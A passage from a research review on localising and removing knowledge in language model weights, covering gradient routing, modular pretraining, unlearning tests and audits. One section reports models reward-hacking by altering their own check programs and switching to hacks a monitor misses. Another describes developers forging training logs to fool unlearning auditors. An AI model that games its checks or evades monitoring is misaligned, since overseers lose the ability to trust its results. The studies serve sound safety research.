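| Method | Computation lost, related subjects | Computation lost, general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5–6% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 350 |

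The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they were trained on fewer subjects with the same amount of computation. Masking removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping more of the related subjects. This suggests that masking also removed some of the biology that the weak filter left in articles on medicine or chemistry.

The further training used equal amounts of biology and other text, and 350 steps included 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the biology in the original data set. It took only 50 steps to restore biology after RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on unwanted text.

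The masked model might resist relearning partly because it is a slightly worse model overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training that matched it on general knowledge. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, though its loss on biology fell faster at first. This suggests that masking resists relearning about as well as filtering does, but not better.

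The researchers measured only losses, because the models were too small to test for dangerous abilities. The method also worked poorly for a developer who wants to offer trusted users the full model. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less computation. A looser version, with more removable neurons and some weights that all the data could update, reduced this shortfall to 30 per cent. After deletion, the looser version's shortfall was 88 per cent, so it removed less biology than either filter.

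### A removable part for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module to each layer for every restricted subject. They trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and code, plus smaller amounts of text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can then switch the modules on or off for different users.

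The results were close to those from training five separate models on filtered data, which takes five times as much computation. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once. The models were also about as resistant to relearning as the filtered ones in a test that used about half a million tokens per subject.

The separation in GRAM is looser than in selective masking. In the 800-million-weight model, text on a restricted subject always updated that subject's module, but it also updated the shared weights about half the time. Switching the module off still removed about as much of the model's ability in the subject as filtering the training data did. The updates from a subject's text can therefore add up to a large total in the shared weights without making those weights much better at the subject on their own.

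With complete labels, switching on one module worked about as well as using a LoRA adapter trained on that subject after the main training run. Several modules could be on at once without making the model worse at the subjects it kept, whereas combining LoRA adapters generally made it worse. When half of the data had no labels, GRAM also removed more than filtering or LoRA did. After removal, it did as well on the restricted subjects as an ordinary model trained with 60 per cent of the computation, compared with 85 per cent for both filtering and LoRA. Even perfect filtering wouldn't bring this figure to zero, because general text teaches much of the language that the restricted subjects use.

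### Routing in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The model may learn to get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If a monitor detects only some hacks and the developer penalizes those, the model can learn the ones the monitor misses.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to decide which weights to update. They added two sets of neurons, one of them removable, to a trained model and froze the model's original weights. Answers that the monitor flagged as hacks updated only the removable set, while all other answers updated both sets. The model also trained on separate tasks without hacks, with the removable set switched off, so that it learned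 to work without those neurons.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, using arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return its solution and the program that checked it, so it could cheat by changing the check. The monitor detected this cheating only when the model replaced the check with one that always passes.

| Training | Answers that were hacks |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
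| Penalty for detected hacks | about 26% |
| Two sets of neurons without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| Routing, before deletion | up to 38% |
| Routing, after deletion | 1.6% |

The penalized model had stopped using the detectable hack and instead removed the rule that each number must appear exactly once, so a developer relying on the monitor might have thought the model was honest. Routing also raised the share of puzzles that the model solved honestly by about 16 percentage points.

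But the routed model never started using the undetected hacks, even before deletion, perhaps because the detectable one already earned full reward. So this test doesn't show whether routing can remove undetected hacks once a model learns them. The evidence on that question comes from six simple tasks with a model of 135 million weights. In some of them, the model used undetected hacks throughout training, and deleting the removable neurons reduced both detectable and undetected hacks.

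The method has other weaknesses. A model that produces only hacks has no honest answers to learn from. Honest answers also update the removable neurons, so deleting those neurons may remove useful skills. When only half of the puzzles allowed hacks, a simpler method worked equally well. That method trains the model with an added prompt instruction that accounts for the hacking, then removes the instruction after training.

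Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion weights to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those had labels. When they later told the model to hack, it did so in none of 99 new tasks. The original model hacked in about 30 per cent, as did a model trained only on honest sessions. These figures come from one training run per method.

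### Removable experts in finished models

Most developers already have a trained model, and the unwanted knowledge could be anywhere in it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move that knowledge into removable parts. Their method, REX, is for mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

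REX first finds the experts that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It adds copies of eight of them to each layer and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and ordinary text updates only the old ones. Two extra terms in the loss train the router to send each kind of text to the right group. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

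The next table shows Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The last column shows its accuracy after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which the researchers had removed the life-science material.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Same RMU clean-up, no experts moved | 41.6% | 78.8% |
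| New experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9% | not reported |
| Both, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Both, fine-tuned with the new experts put back, then deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Deleting the experts without the clean-up preserved about two-thirds of the model's above-chance accuracy, which means that much of the knowledge was still in the other weights. But the choice of experts did matter. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9 per cent.

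The 42.8 per cent figure applies only to a developer who has the removable experts and can put them back before fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so 63.0 per cent is a better guide to what ordinary fine-tuning could restore. Deliberate training on hazardous text might restore more, but Jin and colleagues did not test this.

The full procedure also lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. Most of the loss was in biology and health. The score fell only to 80.7 per cent when the target was cybersecurity.

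### Whether unlabelled data follow the route

A mask determines which weights labelled examples update, but not which weights unlabelled examples update. To test directly where unlabelled text would make its updates, Shilov and colleagues ran new text, without masks, through a model trained with perfect labels for Spanish and English. They measured the gradients in each group of weights, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the removable weights, and English text produced larger ones in the retained weights.

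This supports absorption, but the separation was one-sided, since the retained weights had gradients of similar size for both languages. The retained weights also far outnumber the removable ones, so a small relative change in them can still be large in total. Ward and colleagues found no strong separation between gradients in some of their simple tasks, though they describe these experiments as exploratory and don't report the figures. Roland and colleagues attribute their results with missing labels to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly.

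Ward and colleagues point out that unlabelled data could have little effect on the retained weights for two reasons. The removable weights may already predict the data well, which makes every update smaller. This happens in the model with weights r and f, where the update to r falls from 0.2 to 0.18 but both weights still get equal shares. Alternatively, the removable weights may get a larger share of each update. The gradient of a neuron's outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activity, so if a removable neuron is four times as active on biology text as a retained one, its outgoing weight changes four times as much for the same error signal.

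The two fine-tuned versions of REX give stronger evidence that a removable part can keep knowledge out of the other weights. Both started from the same retained weights and used the same unlabelled data. Having the removable experts in place during fine-tuning lowered the final biology score from 63.0 to 42.8 per cent and lowered the cybersecurity score by less. But this comparison can't separate the two explanations, and Jin and colleagues had already trained the router to send biology text to those experts.

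These methods show that developers can simplify part of the weight table and use it to remove knowledge or behaviour, but not that ordinary training sorts data in the same way. For the arithmetic puzzles, Ward and colleagues trained a control model with the same two sets of neurons but updated both sets on every answer. With one set deleted, this model still hacked in about 22 per cent of its answers, compared with 1.6 per cent for the model trained with routing.

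## Finding the weights that hold memorised text

Memorised text should be an easy case for weight-level attribution, because the model can repeat the text word for word and so training must have changed some of its weights. But nobody knows which weights those are in an ordinary model, so researchers can't check whether a method has found them. One solution is to let a text change only a few chosen weights, as in gradient routing, and then test whether a method finds them.

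### A test with a known answer

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built a test of this kind. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on data from before then. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model, randomly chose a small share of the neurons in its MLP layers, and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model could reproduce the sentence almost perfectly. Their published code covers four models, from GPT-2 to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights.

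A localisation method then names a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer, and its score is

recall = trained neurons that the method names / all trained neurons

If 100 neurons learned the sentence and the method identifies 60 of them, its recall is 0.6. A method that picked 1 per cent of the neurons at random would have an average recall of 0.01.

Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

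- Activations ranks neurons by how active they are on the text.
- Integrated gradients raises a neuron's activity from zero to its usual level and adds up the effect on the probability of the text.
- Zero-Out switches off neurons one at a time and measures the damage.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning. They learn a multiplier for every neuron, trying to keep the text intact while pushing most of the multipliers to zero.

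Chang and colleagues used a deletion test to check whether these methods work on text that a model memorised during ordinary training, rather than on injected sentences. They collected passages that the models could continue almost word for word, switched off the neurons that each method identified, and counted how many tokens of the continuation the model still predicted correctly. A good method should erase the chosen passage and leave the other memorised passages intact.

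Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order, and Hard Concrete did especially well. Switching off the 0.5 per cent of neurons it identified in the largest model made the model forget an average of 57.7 per cent of the tokens in the chosen passage. But with every method, erasing one passage also damaged others. The methods found neurons that help the model repeat memorised text, but these neurons were not specific to one passage.

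A correct answer also means something slightly different in each test. In the injection test, the correct neurons are those whose weights changed. But the model still needs many of its frozen weights to produce the sentence, including the incoming weights that determine when each trained neuron activates. A method that selects an untrained neuron loses credit in this test even if the sentence depends on that neuron, though the same choice could earn a high score in the deletion test.

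### Wrong labels in two layers

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, looked for memorisation in layers instead of neurons. They fine-tuned four small 12-layer language models on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In each task, they gave 15 per cent of the training examples a wrong label, which a model can only learn by memorising it.

In a control test, they let the task with wrong labels change only two neighbouring layers, near the bottom, middle or top of the model. A different task trained all the layers at the same time. They then used four methods to look for the two layers:

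- Layer swapping replaces layers with the same layers from a model trained on correct labels.
- Layer retraining resets layers to their values before fine-tuning, then trains them again on the correctly labelled examples.
- Gradient analysis measures how strongly each layer's weights would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels.
- Probing trains a classifier to recognise mislabelled examples from a layer's activity, and looks for the layer where this becomes much easier.

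Swapping and retraining almost always gave the highest score to a correct layer. Gradients and probing did so just over 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. On Pythia, gradients did little better than guessing, so a large gradient may be a poor guide to where a model stores something. The success of swapping and retraining is partly due to the design of the test, since these methods replace whole layers and the wrong labels had changed whole layers.

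When training on the wrong labels could change every layer, memorisation was spread across several layers. For most combinations of model and task, replacing any single layer undid less than 15 per cent of the memorisation. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, undoing all of it required replacing seven to ten layers. Early layers mattered more overall, but later layers gained importance in tasks where the model did better on new examples. The rank correlation between a model's performance on new examples and the depth of memorisation was between 0.54 and 0.75, depending on the measures used.

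The model's internal representation of the mislabelled examples moved a little at each layer from the correct class towards the wrong one. Replacing the early layers stops this movement before it has gone far. Their high scores may therefore show where memorisation is easiest to interrupt, rather than where most of it takes place.

Maini and colleagues found in 2023 that image classifiers also spread memorisation across their layers. As Dankers and Titov describe the result, the networks memorised mislabelled images with small sets of neurons scattered throughout the architecture. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' results, because the few neurons a model uses to memorise something can be spread across every layer.

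### Guessing and recalling

Earlier studies disagreed about which layers make a model repeat training text word for word. Some pointed to the lower layers, while another reduced memorisation by switching off attention in the highest ones. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue in *Guess or Recall?* that these studies mixed two kinds of text. Their own study used 64-token passages from Pythia's training data whose second half the model reproduces exactly when given the first. In some passages the model can guess most of the second half, for example because it repeats or continues a pattern, but in the others it has to recall it.

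They trained a small image-recognition network to classify passages from the language model's attention patterns, which are part of the model's activity, not its trained weights. The network distinguished guessed, recalled and unmemorised passages well, with an F1 score of at least 89 per cent for every type. This score combines how many passages of a type the network finds with how often it is right when it assigns that type. With an older division into four types, the lowest score was 64.7 per cent. Lower layers were most useful for identifying guessed passages, and the last layers for recalled ones.

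Exact repetition therefore doesn't prove that a model has stored a passage. An induction head could complete some of the guessed passages by copying from the first half, even if they weren't in the training data. Searching for the weights that hold such a passage may instead find weights that carry out a general skill. However, Dentan and colleagues studied only Pythia models and left out the MLP layers. They also didn't switch off the layers they identified, so their results show which attention patterns occur with each kind of text but don't establish which ones produce it.

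Other recent results suggest that precise localisation is still difficult. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, reports precision scores for three methods on personal details such as email addresses and driving licence numbers. The scores are AUCs between 0.500 and 0.520, and 0.5 usually means a method does no better than chance. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2025) compared ways of removing memorised material, including those by Chang and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues. Most of the earlier approaches traded speed against effectiveness. A newer method, Balanced Subnet, did better on several measures.

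### Where to edit a fact

People sometimes look for where a model stores a fact so that they can correct it. Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for facts using causal tracing. They disrupted the model's activity on a prompt, restored one part of it at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited the MLP weights in the layers they had identified, which were usually early or middle layers. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the fact was stored.

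Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference by comparing tracing results with the success of edits in different layers, and found no useful relationship. Dankers and Titov describe editing success as unrelated to the layers that tracing selected, and Chang and colleagues describe the two as uncorrelated. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was in the weights that the editor changed.

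Tracing may still have been right. For example, a model could have three weights, v, q and r, with an output of v × q + r for prompt A and v × q for prompt B. At first v is 3 and the other weights are 0. A training example for prompt A has a target of 6 and, as in the injection test, can change only q. Training raises q to 2, so both outputs become 6, which happens to be correct for B too.

The example changed only q, but the answer for A depends on v too, because setting either weight to zero removes that answer. Suppose the correct answer for A changes to 9, while the answer for B stays the same. Raising q to 3 or v to 4.5 would correct A but make B wrong. Raising r to 3 would correct A without affecting B.

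| Weight | Changed by the example | Needed for the old answer | Best to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Yes | Yes | No |
| v | No | Yes | No |
| r | No | No | Yes |

A method would get credit for finding q in the injection test, and also for finding v in the deletion test. Editing r would work best, though r had nothing to do with the old answer. A real model has far more weights, and the corresponding sets of weights may overlap a great deal, but finding one set doesn't guarantee finding another.

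### Locations that go out of date

Before further training, some developers use localisation to find the parts of a model that a task depends on. They then train only those parts, to protect the model's other abilities. This assumes that the same parts will still matter as the weights change.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They mapped the connections between weight matrices that affected the models' answers on a task, then repeated the mapping during fine-tuning. The important connections moved, even on examples the model had answered correctly from the start. On most tasks, they moved more in the attention layers than in the MLP layers. For example, the distance moved, in the study's units, was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs in a test of continuing repeated names, and 1.20 and 0.41 for a set of factual questions.

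Part of this movement may be noise in the mapping. Two maps of the same model can differ considerably when they are made from different random fifths of the same task's data. For the repeated names, the rank correlation between such attention maps was only 0.66.

The more practical test was whether the original map helped with training. It compared training only the located matrices, only the same number of random ones, and the whole model. The table shows the results when the aim was to unlearn one ability while keeping the model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

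| Ability to unlearn | Matrices trained | Accuracy on that ability | Accuracy on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Hazardous biology | Random | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Hazardous biology | Located | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Continuing repeated sequences | All | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Continuing repeated sequences | Random | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Continuing repeated sequences | Located | 4.5% | 36.7% |

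Restricting training to some of the matrices made the model forget more, but it hardly mattered which ones. Training the located matrices worked better than training random ones by 2 percentage points on biology and 0.3 on repeated sequences. Guessing would score 25 per cent on the biology test, so training random matrices had already removed most of the knowledge the test could detect. Results were similar when the researchers trained the model to do arithmetic. With 500 to 4,000 matrices, accuracy ranged from 71 to 76 per cent for located ones and from 72 to 75 per cent for random ones.

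The researchers think localisation looked useful in earlier unlearning studies because those studies mostly removed factual knowledge, which depends more on MLP layers and moves less. The larger advantage on biology fits this explanation, but the difference is small and comes from only two abilities.

They had better evidence that the timing of the map matters. They fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, mapped the fine-tuned model, and used this later map to choose which matrices to train in a fresh copy. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA. The method isn't yet practical, because a developer would have to fine-tune the whole model before choosing which matrices to train.

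### Patching weights instead of activity

Causal tracing and similar methods restore a model's activity, so they can't easily distinguish a part that stores information from one that passes it on. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies weights instead. It takes two versions of a model, before and after training for some ability, copies the weights of one attention head or neuron from the trained version into the original, and measures how much of the ability returns. In the invented model, copying q from the trained version would restore the whole answer, but copying v would do nothing because v is the same in both versions.

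Their experiments concern instruction following, such as answering entirely in capital letters, and not memorised text. It is hard to judge from one word whether a model is following an instruction, so they measure the similarity between its internal activity and a direction associated with the instruction. A component's score is

(similarity after patching − similarity in the original) / (similarity in the trained model − similarity in the original)

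If the similarity is 0.2 in the original, 0.8 in the trained model and 0.35 after patching, the component restores a quarter of the difference.

For the instruction to use capitals, patching activity mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while patching weights identified neurons in earlier layers. Switching off a few of the heads badly damaged the model's ability to follow it, but restoring them in the original model recovered little of that ability. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons carry much of what training added and that the heads collect and pass on the result.

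They checked this by tracing backwards from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supply them. Across three Llama models, the overlap between these neurons and those found directly by weight patching averaged 34 to 37 per cent, and was 54 to 57 per cent for the best-matching head. This supports a connection between the two groups, though much of each group does not appear in the other.

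Testing every neuron this way took about 20 days of computing for a model with 13 billion weights, so Sun and colleagues also estimate the scores with a faster method, which took 28 seconds. They multiply each weight's change during training by the sensitivity of the similarity to that weight, then add up the products. This is the same kind of product that splits a prediction among weights, but with one sensitivity for the whole of training. The estimate identified about two-thirds of the 20 most important heads in all three models, but its overlap with the 1,000 most important neurons fell from 80 per cent in the smallest model to 49 per cent in the largest.

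Sun and colleagues also used the scores to combine models trained for different purposes, giving each model more influence over the components where its training seemed to matter most. In three of four combinations of coding, mathematics and instruction-following models, the merged model averaged higher across six tests than one made with any existing method they tried. Most of this advantage came from the instruction-following test, so the scores helped preserve the ability the researchers had studied most closely. On the other five tests, at least one existing method had a higher average in each of these three combinations, so the scores were not a better guide to combining models in general.

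## Whether traces in the weights matter when behaviour is the same

Researchers who search for the weights that hold a memorised text assume that it matters which weights training changed. A sceptic could reply that people use a model's weights only to compute its outputs, so if two models gave the same answer to every input, it would make no practical difference which examples had changed which weights. Unlearning tests this view, because it can produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain data but whose weights are still affected by that data.

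### The sceptical case

A finished model's outputs depend on its input and its weights. The weights file doesn't record how the weights got their values, and two identical files give identical models even if their training runs had nothing in common.

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network or reordering its neurons can also change the weight table without changing any output. Suppose we swap neuron 96, the "war" neuron in the small language model described earlier, with neuron 40, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. The model still makes the same predictions, but the passages about war now seem to have shaped neuron 40.

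Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on different data can lead to the same weights. If so, we can't tell from the finished weights which examples produced them.

### The same weights from different data

The four-point regression gives an exact case. Examples a and b have the same input, (1, 1), and targets of 2 and 4. Suppose an analyst replaces them with two copies of a new example that has the same input and a target of 3. If the model predicts p, the slopes of the squared errors for a and b add up to

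2(p − 2) + 2(p − 4) = 4p − 12

The slopes for the two copies add up to 2 × 2(p − 3), which is also 4p − 12. Gradient descent therefore takes the same steps on both data sets and ends at the same weights, (2.5, 0.5). Even someone with every checkpoint couldn't tell whether example a had been in the data.

Thudi and colleagues call this kind of substitution forging. They consider a developer who has promised to unlearn an example and has to convince an auditor, but doesn't want to retrain. The deception works as follows:

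1. During training, the developer keeps a log of the weights before each step and the batch of examples used in it.
2. The auditor repeats each step and compares the result with the next weights in the log. Rounding errors differ between computers, so the auditor accepts any distance up to a small threshold.
3. Wherever a batch contains the unwanted example, the developer finds another batch without it that gives nearly the same update, and writes that batch into the log instead.
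4. The log now passes the check without mentioning the example, but the developer hasn't changed a single weight.

Large batches make the third step easier because they average out the differences between examples. Write σ² for the variance of the update from one random example, added up over all the weights. The average update from b independent examples has a variance of σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average lies at least ε from its expected value is no more than

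σ² / (bε²)

If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, this limit is 0.1 for a batch of 1,000 examples. The updates from two random batches therefore have at least a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of both being within 0.1 of the expected update, and so within 0.2 of each other. With 100,000 examples per batch, the chance rises to at least 0.998. The updates must match at every altered step of a forged log, but a developer who can keep collecting data and enlarging the batches can make the chance of success as close to 1 as desired.

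Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. To replace a step that used the unwanted example, they drew many random batches from the rest of the data and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With 1,000 examples per batch, the forged step ended about 0.000001 from the recorded weights. They concluded that unlearning can't be defined by the weights it produces, or even by the sequence of checkpoints. A developer can only claim to have used a suitable procedure, and an outsider has to be able to check that claim.

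*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies forging to a related dispute, over whether an example was in the training data. It describes how a model's owner can construct a plausible denial, and reports that this can be done efficiently.

Forging supports part of the sceptical case by showing that different data can produce the same weights, so the weights don't identify their training data. But it doesn't show that the missing example had no effect. In the regression, removing example a without replacing it moves the weights to (3, 1). They return to their original values only if the analyst adds data chosen to compensate for the removal.

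### Whether an auditor would notice

Later studies cast doubt on whether forging would fool a careful auditor. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a given training step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) also argues that only a very small set of data can forge a given gradient.

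Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much error an honest log would contain. They repeated recorded training steps on four small models and compared the rounding errors with the errors left by existing forging methods. For a digit classifier trained in batches of 100, repeating a step on the same type of graphics chip gave weights that differed from the recorded ones by about 0.00000001. On a different type of chip, the difference was about ten times as large.

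Forging errors were much larger when the developer had to replace a whole batch. They were at least 10,000 times the largest rounding errors at the usual numerical precision, and still about 100 times as large in bfloat16, a less precise number format. When the developer replaced a single example in a batch, the error ranged from about ten times the rounding error to nearly 100,000 times, depending on the point in training. In bfloat16, it was sometimes no larger than the rounding error.

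Forging worked best for examples on which the model already had a low loss. These examples have small gradients, so they have little effect on the weights in that step, and replacing them hardly changes the average gradient. Examples with large effects, which are common early in training, are harder to replace.

An auditor still has to choose how large a mismatch to accept. Suliman and colleagues found that, with one software setting, repeating an honest training step on a different chip could change the result by 0.000001, which is about the size of the forging error that Thudi and colleagues reported. A threshold strict enough to catch forgers might therefore also reject honest developers.

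A perfect forgery would avoid this problem. Suliman and colleagues proved that, in a fully connected classifier, no two different examples with ordinary labels give the same gradient, so a batch of one cannot be forged. They also showed that larger batches can have infinitely many exact replacements, and they constructed some. But the images they constructed may contain pixel values that no real image could have, and they suspect that finding valid ones takes too much computation.

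*zkUnlearner* (2025) uses cryptographic proofs to verify the unlearning process, as Thudi and colleagues recommended, and includes defences against two known forging methods.

These replies make a detailed training log more trustworthy, but the log is separate from the model. Someone with only the finished weights still can't recover the training history, so the sceptic's main point stands.

### Forgetting judged by outputs and by weights

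The sceptic also assumes that only a finished model's present outputs matter. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, questioned this with the example of a digit classifier that must forget the number 9. A developer could block the answer "9" and have the model choose another digit at random. The weights might still reveal what the model had learned about 9s, even though the outputs no longer would.

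They define forgetting by what an attacker can work out about the forgotten data. A readout function is any calculation that takes the weights and returns some information about that data. An attacker who has the weights can use any readout function, while one who can only submit inputs and see outputs is limited to some of them. Unlearning is complete for a given readout function if its results have the same distribution as they would for a model that had never been trained on the data. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance.

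Golatkar and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Harutyunyan and colleagues later did for sample information. No readout function can increase this divergence, so if it is zero for the weights, it is zero for anything calculated from them, including the outputs. The reverse doesn't hold, because two sets of weights can differ greatly even if their outputs are identical.

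If the developer adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to the weights, the divergence is at most the average of ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, the formula for sample information. Here Δ is the difference between the weights after unlearning (before the noise) and the weights from training without the data, using the same random seed. The developer can lower this bound by making Δ smaller or by adding more noise in the direction of Δ. The method also has to keep the loss on the remaining data low, because setting every weight to zero would remove all the information.

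A difference in weights can matter even between models with identical outputs. For example, a model might store two facts, A and B, in weights u and v, and multiply both by a third weight, g. Its answers are g × u and g × v, and both should equal 1. One developer suppresses both facts by setting g to 0, while another developer's model never learned either. The table shows the result if each developer then trains on fact A alone, with half the squared error as the loss and very small steps.

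| Model | g | u | v | Answers before training | Answer to B after training on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts suppressed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.79 |
| Facts never learned | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In the suppressed model, training on A raises g, which brings back most of the answer to B. The other model has no answer to B to bring back. A test of current outputs can't distinguish the two models, but a little further training can.

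Tests of outputs remain common. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, notes that methods that update the weights rely on the assumption that answers to a set of test questions are enough to measure remaining knowledge. Other methods act only while the model is running, for example by altering its input or internal activity. They leave the weights unchanged, so they can pass a test of outputs while completely failing Golatkar and colleagues' stricter test.

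### Facts that return after further training

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran much the same test on language models as the one in the table above. They define a fact as removed if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that date, the weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the founding year been 1949.

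Researchers can't directly measure whether knowledge remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so they use a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another. They unlearn the whole set, train the model again on four-fifths of it, and test the model on the remaining fifth. If it answers correctly, the knowledge must have survived in the weights, because the further training could not have supplied it.

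Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Three of the data sets contained facts from the model's original training: the years of historical events, general knowledge, and hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. One raises the loss on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text, another trains on wrong answers, and the third is RMU. They report the results as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

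For every method and each of these three data sets, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5 per cent. Stronger unlearning did not reliably prevent recovery. In one series of tests, retraining still recovered much of the unlearned knowledge after RMU had reduced accuracy on other questions to 25 per cent.

The recovery rate counts lucky guesses, so it overstates how much knowledge survived. Suppose the original model scored 60 per cent on questions with four possible answers. A model with no knowledge would score about 25 per cent by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would correspond to about 79 per cent of the original accuracy above chance, which is still substantial.

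The results differed for a fourth data set of random names and birth years, which the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. This may mean that retraining recovered almost none of the facts those methods had targeted, since a model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse, so tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more effective than it is. They tried only one such data set.

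To check that the method could detect hidden knowledge, they also built a model that they knew contained some. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays until it scored 98 per cent. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays while keeping the rest. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 per cent, though the layers first trained on them hadn't changed. Retraining raised it to 83 per cent.

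A low recovery rate is harder to interpret than a high one. If a model suppressed each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others, even if all of them were still in the weights. The method also needs independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming, where training on one task improves performance on others.

The problem persists in newer models. In 2026, Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 after RMU alone had lowered its biology score. Fine-tuning the model on instructions without any life science restored most of the loss, so the weights had probably retained much of the knowledge.

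### Copying behaviour into fresh weights

Unlearning methods also leave a model with imperfect outputs, so a better test of behaviour might reveal the surviving knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this less likely by training a model to copy the outputs of one that had never seen the unwanted data. They used distillation, which trains a "student" to match the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to each possible next word.

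In the language experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove Korean from a model with 100 million weights that had trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The teacher had the same design but had trained only on the English. They trained two students to match the teacher on both languages, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. In a similar experiment, the skills to keep were addition and subtraction, and the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

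Both students matched the teacher closely. But when the researchers trained all three models on the unwanted material, the student that had started from the original weights learned it much faster than the teacher and the student with fresh weights, who learned at about the same rate as each other. This happened in both experiments and at every learning rate tested.

The students didn't match the teacher perfectly, and they might still have differed from each other on inputs the researchers didn't try. This is still better evidence than ordinary unlearning provides, because the two students had the same teacher and the same goal. They differed in their starting weights, and distillation had not erased that difference.

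Lee and colleagues next replaced the ideal teacher with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Copying one of these into fresh weights again made the unwanted skill slower to return, in some cases almost as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. How much slower depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher made with RMU kept 62 per cent accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8 per cent on those to remove, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for another method, and the RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning.

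Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

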